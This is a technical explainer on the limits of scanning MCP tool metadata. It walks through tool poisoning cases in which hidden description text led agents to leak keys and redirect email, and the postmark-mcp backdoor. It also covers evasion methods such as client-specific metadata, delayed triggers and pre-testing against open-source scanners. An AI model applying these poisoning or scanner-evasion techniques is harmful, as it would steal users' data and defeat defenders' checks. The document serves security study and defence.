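# What scanning of MCP tool descriptions cannot see, and what must complement it

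## How agents connect to tools and what a metadata scanner reads

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools and data sources. A language model only produces text, so an AI agent combines one with software that can act on some of that text. When the model writes a request to search a database or send an email, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. MCP sets a common format for these requests and results, so a tool written once can work with many applications. In July 2026, MCP's main software development kits were reported to have close to half a billion downloads a month, though this figure doesn't show how many users they have (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

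Connecting an agent to a tool exposes it to text that somebody else wrote, some of which may be hostile. Security companies therefore offer metadata scanners, programs that assess a connection from the information it provides about its tools, usually before anyone uses them. How much a scanner can determine depends first on which text exists when it runs and which text comes later.

### Hosts, clients and servers

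The host is the AI application, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers the tools. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host creates a separate client for each server, so an editor connected to an error-tracking server and a server for the user's files runs two clients. Servers can also offer resources (file-like data, such as documents or database records) and prompts (ready-made templates), but tools matter most here because the model can invoke them without the user selecting them.

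An MCP server often runs on the user's own computer. The host starts such a local server with a command from a configuration file, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output ("stdio"), the text channels that an operating system gives to every program. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the host reaches it over HTTP at a web address. A local server typically serves a single client, while a remote one typically serves many.

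The main security difference between local and remote servers is who holds the code. A local server's program is on the user's disk, where the user could in principle read it or keep an old version. With a remote server, the user has only an address, and the operator can replace the code behind it at any time without changing the user's configuration.

Either kind of server will respond to a scanner as it would to a host, unless the operator requires a login. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from the web-security company PortSwigger, describes a website's MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client, whether or not it is an AI assistant.

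### One forecast, from configuration to answer

The Model Context Protocol's official tutorial, *Build an MCP server*, shows developers how to build a local weather server for Claude Desktop. One of the server's two tools, `get_forecast`, is enough to show the whole sequence.

The user adds an entry for the server to the host's configuration file. The entry contains a name for the server ("weather") and a command with its arguments, which tell the host to run the file `weather.py`. The user writes this text or copies it from whoever distributes the server. The host reads the entry, but little or none of it reaches the model. The server's name may reach the model because, when two servers each offer a tool called `search`, a host may tell them apart by putting a server identifier in front of the tool name.

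**Listing the tools.** The client sends a `tools/list` request. Under the July 2026 revision, which dropped the opening handshake, every request carries the protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's own name and version. The server returns a list of tool definitions. The specification's page on tools, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the fields of a definition:

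- a name, and optionally a title and icons for display
- a description in ordinary language
- an input schema, which is a formal statement of the parameters that the tool takes, each of which can have a description of its own
- optionally, an output schema for the structure of the results
- optionally, annotations about the tool's behaviour

The description of `get_forecast` is a single phrase about getting a forecast for a location, and the parameters are a latitude and a longitude. The server's developer wrote all of it. In the Python version of the tutorial, the software kit builds the tool definition from the comment at the top of the function, so a note that programmers would ordinarily write for each other becomes text for a model.

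The annotations consist mainly of four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open-ended outside world. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stress that none of these hints is guaranteed to describe what the tool does, and that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The defaults are cautious, since a tool without annotations is treated as potentially destructive. But the format does not prevent a dishonest developer from marking a destructive tool as read-only.

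At this point the developer's text enters the model's context, the text the model works from when it generates a response. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry that the model can use. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and the application's own system prompt (its standing instructions to the model). So an outside developer's description of a weather tool is in the same prompt as the application's rules before the model has called any tool.

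The user asks about the weather in Sacramento. The model has that question and the tool definitions in its context, and it writes a tool call consisting of the name `get_forecast` and a pair of coordinates. The specification recommends that applications show the user these inputs and let the user refuse the call. The client then sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request. The context now holds text written by the host's developer, the server's developer, the user and the model.

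**The result.** The weather server gets all its weather data from the US National Weather Service. It makes one request to find the forecast grid for the coordinates and another to fetch the forecast, then formats the next five periods as text with their temperature, wind and detailed forecast. The server returns this text to the client as the tool result, and the host adds it to the conversation. The server's developer wrote the labels, but the forecast comes from the Weather Service, a fifth author that neither the configuration entry nor the tool's description mentions.

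The Python version of the tutorial's other tool, `get_alerts`, routinely returns instructions, because its results include the safety advice that the Weather Service attaches to its warnings. Error messages can also reach the model as text. If the server cannot fetch a forecast, it returns a message saying so, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its parameters and try again.

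**The answer.** The model writes a reply from the forecast in its context, and the host displays it.

A server can depart from this sequence. It may respond to a call with a request of its own, such as for the user to fill in a form (elicitation) or for the client's model to generate text (sampling, which the 2026 revision deprecates). The list of tools may also change after the client has fetched it. In the Model Context Protocol documentation's example, the list counts as fresh for five minutes. A server can notify subscribed clients of a change, but the documentation describes delivery of these notices as "best effort" and advises clients to keep requesting the list anyway.

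### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The weather example shows why the risk exists, since one context holds text from five authors and only some of them should be giving instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, wrote in an April 2025 post about MCP that a model will trust anyone who can get convincing text into its context. An attacker therefore needs only a place to put text that the model will read, without access to the user's machine or to the model itself.

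Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in tool metadata. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. They defined the attack in terms of tool descriptions, but the term also covers injection in other metadata, such as the description of a single parameter.

The model receives a tool's full description, while the user typically sees a shortened version in the application's window. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer exploited this difference. They built a tool that adds two numbers, gave it an extra parameter, hid instructions in its description, and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the user's MCP configuration file and private login keys and sent them to the server through the extra parameter. Cursor asked the user to confirm the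 call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the stolen keys.

In their other experiment, the agent was connected to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. The addition tool's description contained false rules about how to use the email tool. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require a call to the malicious tool, because the tool's description was already in the agent's context. This is a strong reason to examine metadata before use, because a check that waits for a suspicious tool to run can happen too late or not at all.

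A company that offers a security product ran these demonstrations on a single application, and the notice gives no success rates. Larger tests have since confirmed that the attack works outside staged demonstrations. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios through 12 agent frameworks (the software libraries from which developers build agents) and 18 models. Of these scenarios, 26 put the attack in the tool description. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, counting as a success anything from a call the agent issued to the attacker's tool to a verified theft of secrets. Rates for individual models ran from 0.4% to 49.7%, so the average predicts little about any particular agent.

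Shaikh and Montaruli also looked at where an attacker's text gets in. They found that frameworks copy three fields into the model's context word for word:

- the tool description, which matters while the model plans what to do
- the descriptions inside the input schema, which matter while it fills in the parameters
- the tool response, which matters while it works through the result

A review of the code of the 12 frameworks found no deliberate defence against poisoned tools. Only a tool's description and schema are metadata. A scan before use cannot detect output-borne injection, which is prompt injection in the tool's response, because the tool has not yet returned a response.

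### What exists at the moment of the scan

One example of such a scanner is *Agent Scan*, from the software-security company Snyk. It searches the machine for the configuration files of known AI applications to find the servers they list. It then connects to each server, requests the tool descriptions, runs some checks locally, and sends the tool names and descriptions to Snyk for further analysis. By default it scans each server once, but security teams can also set it to repeat the scan in the background at regular intervals.

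A local server returns its tool list only while it is running, so a scanner has to start it by executing the command whose safety is in question. Snyk warns its users about this. Its scanner asks for consent before starting each local server, and Snyk advises running the scanner in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, when the configuration comes from a third party.

Cisco's *MCP Scanner* can scan saved files without a live server. It can use pattern-matching rules, a language model acting as judge, and a commercial inspection service, alone or in combination. It reads a server's prompts, resources and general instructions as well as its tool metadata. A copy of the declared text is enough for a scan, and the verdict applies to that copy.

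The table sets out what a metadata scanner has before it when it examines a server before use.

| Text | Who writes it | At the moment of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration: server name, launch command or web address | The user, or whoever supplied the entry | Available |
| Tool names, titles and descriptions | The server's developer or operator | Available, as returned to the scanner |
| Input and output schemas, including parameter descriptions | The server's developer or operator | Available, as returned to the scanner |
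| Annotations | The server's developer or operator | Available, but only as unverified hints |
| Tool results, including error messages | The server's developer or operator, and any outside source that the server draws on | Does not exist yet |
| Later versions of the metadata | The server's developer or operator | Does not exist yet |
| Requests from the server to the model or the user | The server's developer or operator | Does not exist yet |

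For the weather server, then, the scanner has a launch command, a short description and two parameters, but no forecast. A scanner could in principle call the tool and inspect the result, but it would get only today's forecast for one place, and the next call would return different text. Trial calls are also risky for tools that send email or delete records, and the annotations that might indicate which tools are safe to try come from the same developer whose server is being scanned.

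Analyzing a server's source code is a different method, which Cisco provides as a separate command. It requires access to the code, so it can rarely be used on remote servers.

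## The case for scanning descriptions and configurations, and its test record

A metadata scanner can check only part of what will reach the model, but it can do so before the model reads any of it. This matters because a poisoned description can do harm even if its tool is never called, as in the email experiment. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) give this as their reason for screening servers before installation.

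Hosts have done little checking of their own. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test server with misleading tool metadata and ran it 15 times in each of ten combinations of host and model. With mid-2025 models, the attack succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average. They also wrote a configuration entry whose launch command gave the server far more access than it needed, and the hosts ran the command every time.

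Users are not a reliable check either, and even a mediocre program that reads every description in full can improve on them. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, built a mock marketplace of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people, mostly researchers, developers or students, to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. When Song and colleagues then told the participants that four of the servers were malicious, one participant found all four and eight found none.

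Matching patterns and detecting changes at the start of a session should also add negligible delay, according to Shaikh and Montaruli, since none of the 12 agent frameworks they studied requests the tool list more than once per session. A scan doesn't need the user's conversation or documents, so it reveals little to a hostile remote server except that somebody requested the list. This advantage is weaker for local servers, because the scanner has to run their code.

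Configurations often contain clearer evidence than descriptions do. A scanner can see a launch command that gives a server access to the whole disk, or a login token pasted into an example. Li and Gao ran a credential finder over 5,659 configuration examples from the marketplace mcp.so and found nine access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, five of which still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have put malicious metadata into its owner's servers.

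Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran a configuration scanner called mcp-audit on ten remote servers. It reported missing authentication on seven. Four of those let anyone use their tools without logging in, while the other three required a login that wasn't listed in their configuration entries. Ten servers are too few to estimate a rate, and the scanner also wrongly flagged an official MCP reference server as an imitation of another package. But a reviewer can check a report of missing authentication by trying to connect, which is much easier than deciding what the writer of a description intended.

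### How the scans work

The simplest method is pattern matching. A pattern rule specifies a form of text, such as a command followed by the name of a tool. The scanner requests the tool list and flags each description that matches a rule. The same text always gets the same result, and a reviewer can see which words caused the flag. But a rule matches only the form of the words, so it can also flag commands that honest developers write, for example to explain which of two tools the model should call first.

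A language model can take the context into account. Cisco's scanner can use a model as a judge alongside its pattern rules, and AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, relies on models for its whole audit of MCP servers. Its developers describe the process in *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). If the scanner has the server's source code, a model first works out what the project does. It then searches the code for flaws, opening files and following connections between them as a human reviewer would. Finally, a model reviews the candidate findings, removes those that look mistaken and writes up the rest in a fixed format.

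This audit uses ten rules, written as instructions to the model, including rules for tool poisoning and rug pulls. Each rule defines a type of vulnerability, describes its signs in code, and lists when the model should not report it. These exclusions take up much of the text because, according to Yang and colleagues, a model's main failing as an auditor is reporting too much.

The scanner's model has to read hostile text to judge it, so the scanner itself is open to prompt injection. A malicious server could include instructions to drop a finding or end the scan. AI-Infra-Guard's prompts instruct the model to treat everything it examines as data. The surrounding software enforces firmer limits. Text from the server cannot add tasks or end the audit, and the model cannot open files outside that server's folder. Yang and colleagues regard such protection as a neglected requirement for any security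 tool built on a language model.

AI-Infra-Guard can also scan a running server without its source code. It lists the tools, picks out those that look dangerous, generates several test inputs for each type of threat, calls the tools with them and examines the responses. Only the response counts as evidence, because the scanner wrote the suspicious input itself. If the scanner sends an input meant to trick a database, for example, the evidence would be a reply containing the database's contents. The scan covers only the inputs that the scanner tried, and a server may respond differently to a scanner than to a user.

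Pinning detects changes to a tool's description or schema without judging whether the text looks malicious. When the user approves a server, the software computes and stores a hash of each tool's description and schema, a short string that changes if even one character of the text changes. On each later connection, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If they differ, it raises an alert or blocks the tool until the user approves the new version.

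Pinning matters because servers change after installation, often without the user choosing to update them. Many launch commands download the newest version of a server each time they run, and Li and Gao found that hosts accept the updated metadata without validating it. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares one tool list with the next. Pinning would catch a rug pull in the metadata regardless of its wording. It would not protect users if the approved version was already poisoned, or detect a change to a server's code that leaves the metadata unchanged.

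### Tests on known attacks

Shaikh and Montaruli built their own scanner to test what pattern rules can achieve, so their result describes a method, not a commercial product. Its three rules flagged instruction-like wording, encoded text and descriptions over 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers. The scanner rejected a scenario if it flagged any of the scenario's descriptions.

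The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged 9 of the 125 benign descriptions (7.2%). The rule for instruction-like wording accounted for all 20 detections. The length rule matched two scenarios, both of which the wording rule also caught. The encoding rule matched none because it did not cover the encoding used in the test attacks. Without the length and encoding rules, the scanner would have made the same 20 detections with six false alarms instead of nine.

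Some of the 25 missed scenarios delivered their attack outside the description, for instance in a tool result, which a description scanner does not check. The others put it in the metadata but used wording, languages or characters that the rules did not cover. Among the false alarms, six of the nine benign descriptions named another tool from the same server for a legitimate reason, such as recommending it for a related task, and the rule could not distinguish this from an attacker's command.

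The count of 20 gives every scenario equal weight, although some are far more dangerous than others. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran the attacks against agents, the most successful class was parameter binding, which concerns how a tool's inputs get their values. It succeeded in 51.9% of the runs with a verdict, and the scanner missed it. The scanner also missed text hidden in special Unicode characters, but that attack never succeeded in 209 runs, so missing it would not have harmed these agents. A detection rate weighted by harm could be higher or lower than 44.4%.

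In the other large test, Zhao and colleagues built 120 malicious servers from a pool of harmful and harmless parts, ten for each of 12 attack categories. They ran two scanners and counted a detection only if the scanner identified the actual attack. One of them, mcp-scan, which Invariant Labs built and Snyk now maintains as Agent Scan, detected 4 of the 120.

That figure understates how well mcp-scan did its own task, which was to analyze tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools. Only ten of the 120 servers had poisoned tool descriptions, and mcp-scan detected four of them, roughly the same share as Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner found. It detected none of the other 110, most of which had their harmful part elsewhere, such as in the start-up code, a document the server provides or the program behind a tool. But the lower figure, four of 120, is the relevant one for a user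 who takes a clean scan to mean that a server is safe.

AI-Infra-Guard, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, did much better because it could read the source code. In 11 of the 12 categories it detected 63 of 110 servers, and Zhao and colleagues list the twelfth, harmful output from prompt templates, among its weak ones. Grouping the 11 categories by where the attack was located shows a sharp divide:

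| Location of the attack | Servers detected by AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|
| Launch settings and program code | 45 of 50 |
| Metadata of servers, tools, resources and prompts | 9 of 40 |
| Output of tools and resources | 9 of 20 |

It detected four of ten on tool metadata alone, no more than mcp-scan. Its advantage therefore came from reading code, which a user rarely has for a remote server. At least with GPT-4o in 2025, the model was good at finding harmful code but poor at judging persuasive text. This suggests that a language model won't easily recognize the misleading descriptions that pattern rules miss.

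The perfect scores within these groups call for some caution because the stock of parts contained only five malicious launch commands and seven malicious pieces of start-up code. Servers in the same category must have shared some of them, so the scanner may have made ten detections by recognizing only a handful of parts. The scanner has also changed since the test, and the test did not measure how the design that Yang and colleagues described in 2026 performs on a stronger model.

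Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and Zhao and colleagues found the results unstable. Ten minutes is too long for a check every time an application starts, but the price would be modest for a marketplace that scans each new server once.

### What scanners flag on public servers

Tests on known attacks can't show how a scanner behaves on the servers people install. In April 2026 Cankurt, who runs a website that reviews security software, ran the pattern rules of Cisco's scanner on 33 local servers with 433 tools in total. The rules produced 27 flags on ten servers, and 25 of the flags were rated high severity.

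Cankurt reviewed all 27 flags and judged six to be genuine concerns. All eight flags for prompt injection came from ordinary instructions about which tool to call first. Ten more came from text describing what the product was for, such as a browser tool that takes screenshots. The remaining three were plain errors. One rule took the word "name" in a description of project data as a sign of personal information. Another flagged a tool because its description mentioned web scripts, although it explained that the tool removed them.

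This makes 21 of the 27 flags (78%) false or unhelpful. Shaikh and Montaruli's 7.2% is the share of harmless descriptions that their scanner flagged, so the two figures are not comparable. A scanner that flags only a small share of harmless descriptions can still produce mostly false alarms if very few of the descriptions it reads are malicious. Cankurt was the only reviewer, and he tested the pattern rules without Cisco's model-based judge.

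Even the six genuine concerns were powerful functions rather than attacks. They included a file search that could locate private keys and a database tool that could run arbitrary commands. Knowing about these before installing a server is useful, but the exercise included no server known to be malicious, so it can't show how many malicious servers a scanner would miss.

Cankurt also ran mcp-scan on the same 33 servers. That version requested each tool list twice and compared the copies, which is similar to pinning but over a shorter period. It reported a change on every server, and all 33 changes looked harmless to him. An alert that every server triggers doesn't help the user decide which to suspect. A tool that pins metadata therefore has to separate meaningful edits from routine variation, or the user will learn to approve everything. In interviews by Song and colleagues, 9 of the 20 participants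 said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after their first few uses.

Marketplaces could scan servers once for everybody. To test whether they did, Song and colleagues made a weather server whose tool had a harmless name and description but called a second, hidden function in the code. They submitted it to Smithery, mcp.so and Glama. Smithery labelled servers "scanned" after they had been through its automated tools, and Glama gave each server a security label. All three accepted the weather server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

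The test was mild because, for ethical reasons, the hidden function was a harmless stand-in. A code scanner that found no malicious operation would have been right. However, the server was openly documented as simulating malicious behavior, and whatever checks the marketplaces ran did not catch this. A description scanner could not have helped, because the tool's description contained nothing malicious. The label may even do harm, since at least 14 of the 20 participants said that a professional appearance or a marketplace's security assurances could make them more trusting.

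Scans of whole registries have found few suspicious descriptions. Li and Gao ran their screening tool, MCPInspect, on servers from four registries, including mcp.so. It identified 18 servers with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions and 833 with exploitable flaws in their code. The four registries listed 52,539 servers in mid-2025, so even if the tool examined only a third of them, 18 would be about one in a thousand.

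The true number could be considerably higher, because 18 counts only what one scanner recognized. Cankurt cites a study by Hasan and colleagues that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, more than fifty times the share that scanner found. The difference probably comes more from what each team counted as poisoning than from the servers themselves. Anyone interpreting a scan result therefore has no firm figure for how common malicious servers are.

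### What a flag or a clean result is worth

The meaning of a scan result depends heavily on that unknown share. Suppose that 1% of servers are malicious, that each server has one tool, and that a scanner has the rates Shaikh and Montaruli measured. Of 10,000 servers, 100 are then malicious and 9,900 are harmless. The scanner flags about 44 of the malicious servers and 713 of the harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged server is malicious is

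(0.01 × 0.444) / (0.01 × 0.444 + 0.99 × 0.072) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%.

A reviewer would have to examine about 17 flagged servers to find one that is malicious. The scanner also passes about 56 malicious servers and 9,187 harmless ones, so a server with a clean scan has about a 0.6% chance of being malicious, down from 1% before the scan. The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares of malicious servers, the highest of which comes from Hasan and colleagues.

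| Assumed share of malicious servers | Risk after a flag | Risk after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 5.5% | 26% | 3.4% |

In every row, a flag multiplies the odds that a server is malicious by about six (44.4 divided by 7.2), and a clean scan multiplies them by 0.6 (55.6 divided by 92.8). A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect a server more closely, but weak grounds for accusing its developer. A clean scan removes about two-fifths of the risk at best. That makes the scan worth running, since it costs almost nothing, but it can't justify giving the server any access the user would have withheld without a scan.

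The calculation combines Shaikh and Montaruli's detection rate, which is per scenario, with their false-alarm rate, which is per description. Their 45 scenarios contained 95 descriptions, and a flag on any one description was enough to reject its scenario. A malicious server with a single tool gives the scanner fewer chances, so the detection rate for such servers could be below 44.4%. The scenarios are also a catalogue of techniques, not a sample of the attacks in circulation. If most real attackers copy the crudest examples, the scanner would catch a larger share of attacks than it did in the test.

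A harmless server with several tools is more likely to be flagged than a single harmless description. The servers in Cankurt's sample had 13 tools on average. If each harmless description had an independent 7.2% chance of a flag, 62% of harmless servers with 13 tools would receive at least one. In practice flags cluster, because a developer who writes one description as a command tends to write the others that way too. One browser server accounted for nine of Cankurt's 27 flags, and the rules flagged 30% of the servers. That is still about four times the rate per description in the other test, and it is closer to what a user who scans whole servers would experience.

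### An attacker who can run the same scanner

All these figures come from attacks that were chosen before the scan. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques and applied the rules once, and the rules recognized 44.4% of the attacks. That rate predicts future detection only if attackers write their descriptions without regard to the scanner.

Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard are open source, so an attacker can privately run the same scanner that users run and hold back a malicious server until its scan is clean. If the rules are fixed and the scanner always gives the same verdict on the same text, every server this attacker publishes will pass, whether the scanner scored 44% or 95% on the old test set. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a system that automatically generates poisoned metadata and reached an 84.2% attack success rate while avoiding detection.

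In the earlier example, if every malicious server had passed the same scanner before release, the scanner would flag only harmless ones. Removing those would leave malicious servers as a slightly larger share of the remainder, so the risk after a clean scan would rise from 1% to about 1.1%. Real attackers presumably include both careful and careless ones, so the actual risk after a clean scan lies between the 0.6% of the fixed test and this 1.1%, but none of the tests measured where.

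A scanning service can make it harder for attackers to test against it in advance by keeping part of its analysis on its own machines, as Snyk does, and changing it without notice. It can also rescan published servers after each change, so that an attack has to pass future versions of the scanner as well as the current one. The instability that Zhao and colleagues criticized in model-based scanning also helps here, because one clean result does not guarantee the next. A description that passes must still get a model to act, and the attacker may have to give up the most effective wording to pass. Shaikh and Montaruli describe scanning as a partial control that makes the most direct attacks harder. In their results, however, the attack class that worked best on agents was one that the scanner already missed.

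Pinning is much less exposed to this problem, because even an attacker who knows exactly how the hash works cannot edit an approved description without changing the hash. The attacker can still leave the approved text alone and put the harm in the server's behavior.

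## Servers that behave differently by client, time or circumstance

A scan usually takes place before the user's session, and a server can behave differently in the two. A conditional server is one whose metadata or behavior depends on who makes the request, when, or in what circumstances. Many legitimate servers are conditional. A weather server returns a new forecast every day, and a company's server may offer administrators more tools than guests. A hostile developer can use conditional behavior to make a server look harmless to a scanner and harm its users later.

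*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, puts such changes under one entry, "Rug Pull / Dynamic Behavior Change". That entry is too broad for choosing a defense, because pinning stops some of these servers but not others.

### Four cases, and what pinning catches

A server can send different metadata to different clients, such as a clean description to a scanner and a poisoned one to a coding agent. It can distinguish them by the client name and version that requests normally carry. Pinning can fail if the user's software stores a hash on its first connection, because it records the poisoned description as the approved one and every later copy will match. The hash helps only if it comes from the text that the reviewer scanned, for instance through a public log, and the user's client compares its own copy with that hash.

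**Metadata that changes after approval.** In the simplest rug pull, a server changes a tool's metadata after the user has approved it. Pinning catches the change at the next comparison. An honest server can notify clients of a change, but the protocol doesn't require them to ask for the user's approval again (*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, 2026). The hash should also cover the configuration entry. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites MCPoison, a 2025 vulnerability in which agents built into code editors kept trusting an approved tool configuration after someone had changed what it executed.

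A server can change what a tool does without changing the tool's description, and a hash of the metadata can't detect this. It happens in non-malicious software too. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared successive releases of several MCP servers. Two releases of the reference server for the version-control program Git could handle the same call differently, although the relevant tool definition was the same. In GitHub's server, a call that gives only a name creates a public code repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. GitHub changed the tool definition along with that default, so comparing hashes would have raised an alert.

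A server's program can contain a trigger from the start, such as a date, a company's name in the input, or a certain number of calls, and do harm only when that condition is met. Pinning can't detect this because neither the metadata nor the program changes.

For a local server, the user can also store a hash of the whole program. The table compares the two kinds of hash.

| Case | Hash of the metadata | Hash of a local program |
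|---|---|---|
| Metadata differs by client | Works only against the reviewer's copy | No |
| Metadata changes after approval | Yes | Yes, if the new text came with new code |
| Behavior changes under fixed metadata | No | Yes, unless the change is in an outside service that the program calls |
| Behavior depends on a trigger | No | No |

### The postmark-mcp package

The best-known real attack of this kind used `postmark-mcp`, a package that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its developer distributed it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In September 2025 Koi, a company that sells monitoring of such packages, reported that the first 15 versions had worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. According to Koi's timeline, nothing else changed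 in that version. The tool still sent the user's emails and reported success, so the assistant had no sign that anything was wrong.

Postmark confirmed the account and said it had no connection with the package, which was impersonating it. According to Koi, the developer had taken the code from Postmark's public GitHub repository, added the line, and published the result on npm under the same name.

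ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the harmful version to 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The backdoor was therefore public for about eight days before Koi's report. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove copies that users had already installed.

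How much email he collected is unknown. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth of them were in active use, at about 300 organizations. ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, little more than one week at Koi's rate. Downloads also include automated copies and repeat installations, so the number of victims could be far smaller than either figure suggests.

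Users whose launch command fetched the newest version would have received the extra line the next time the host started, unlike users who had pinned version 1.0.15. If that line was the only change, as Koi reports, neither a description scanner nor a metadata hash could have distinguished the two versions. Koi says its own product flagged the package because its behavior had changed between versions. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but comparing behavior across versions is the right method for this attack because the difference was in the code.

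### Why a better classifier does not help

Suppose two servers give a scanner exactly the same configuration, the same tool list and the same replies to any trial calls. One is honest, and the other will start copying its users' email next week. The scanner's verdict depends only on what it observed. Since it observed the same things in both cases, it must treat the two servers alike. A scanner that uses a language model may give different verdicts on different runs, but each verdict is then equally likely for both servers. If O stands for everything the scanner observed,

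P(flag | O, hostile server) = P(flag | O, honest server).

A scanner that reads only tool descriptions cannot distinguish two servers that have the same descriptions but behave differently, however good its classifier is. Versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` are close to such a pair.

With Shaikh and Montaruli's rules, a flag multiplied the odds of malice by about six. But if a hostile server copies an honest server's descriptions word for word, the rules flag both at the same rate, so a flag leaves the odds unchanged. If 1% of such servers are hostile, then 1% of the flagged ones and 1% of the cleared ones are hostile. Stricter rules would flag more servers of both kinds without helping to tell them apart.

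The argument applies only to servers whose answers really do match, and an attacker may misjudge what a scanner will ask. A server that behaves well most of the time to avoid notice also harms fewer people. But an attacker who wants one particular company's data loses almost nothing by sparing everyone else.

To tell the two servers apart, a defender has to observe something that differs between them. The developer's reputation would not have helped with `postmark-mcp`, whose developer, according to Koi, used his real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects. Popularity is not much better. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found practically no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of weaknesses. Popular servers did somewhat better after an adjustment for code size and age, but all the visible signals together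 explained very little. Most of these weaknesses were careless settings rather than attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence about malicious developers.

### What trial calls can find

A scanner can also call a server's tools and look for bad behavior directly. Suppose that a server misbehaves on a fraction q of requests, chosen independently each time. A single probe, or trial call, misses the misbehavior with probability 1 − q, and n probes all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability of catching it at least once is therefore

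1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Share of requests with misbehavior (q) | Chance that 10 probes catch it | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once takes about 3/q probes, where q is the chance that a single probe triggers it. A scan of 299 calls, enough when q is 1%, may be practical for one weather lookup tool, but much less so for a server with dozens of tools, or for a tool that sends messages or charges for each call.

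The same formula applies to users. An agent that makes 50 calls a day to a server with q = 1% has a 95% chance of encountering the misbehavior within six days, while a scanner that makes ten calls will probably miss it.

The calculation assumes that the scanner recognizes misbehavior whenever it occurs. If it recognizes only half of the cases, q is effectively halved, and the scanner needs 598 probes instead of 299. Some misbehavior is very hard to recognize. In one attack that Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested, the server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as a different company's shares. This deceived agents in 90.6% of sessions, and in 74.0% even when a monitor compared each reply with the server's earlier, honest ones.

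The more serious assumption is that the scanner's calls are as likely to trigger the misbehavior as a user's are. If the trigger is a date next month or a customer name the scanner never mentions, q is zero for the scanner, and the formula gives a probability of zero for any n, even though q may be 100% for the intended victim.

A trigger can also be a call count. Rostamzadeh and colleagues built servers that returned correct results for a set number of calls and then began to alter them, while the tool definitions stayed the same. Such a server doesn't need to recognize a scanner. If it starts altering results at the tenth call, nine probes will find nothing and the tenth can expose it, so the chance of detection jumps at that call instead of rising gradually as in the formula. A scanner could make more calls, but it has no way to determine how many are needed.

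Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran 360 tasks on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted an attack as successful when the agent's final answer adopted the server's false value. On average across the models, 69.5% of the attacks succeeded. The agents were much better at resisting attempts to extract secrets. One such attack, in which the server suddenly tried to obtain data outside its task, succeeded in at most 11.4% of sessions on any model. The high average comes mainly from attacks that falsify or withhold data, which an agent has few ways to check. One of the nine attack types, withholding the data, succeeded almost every time.

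They attribute the success to the trust that an agent builds up during the honest phase. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't vary when the attack starts and left that to later work. An agent might believe a false share price just as readily on the first call. The experiment does show that agents commonly accept altered results from a server whose earlier results were all honest.

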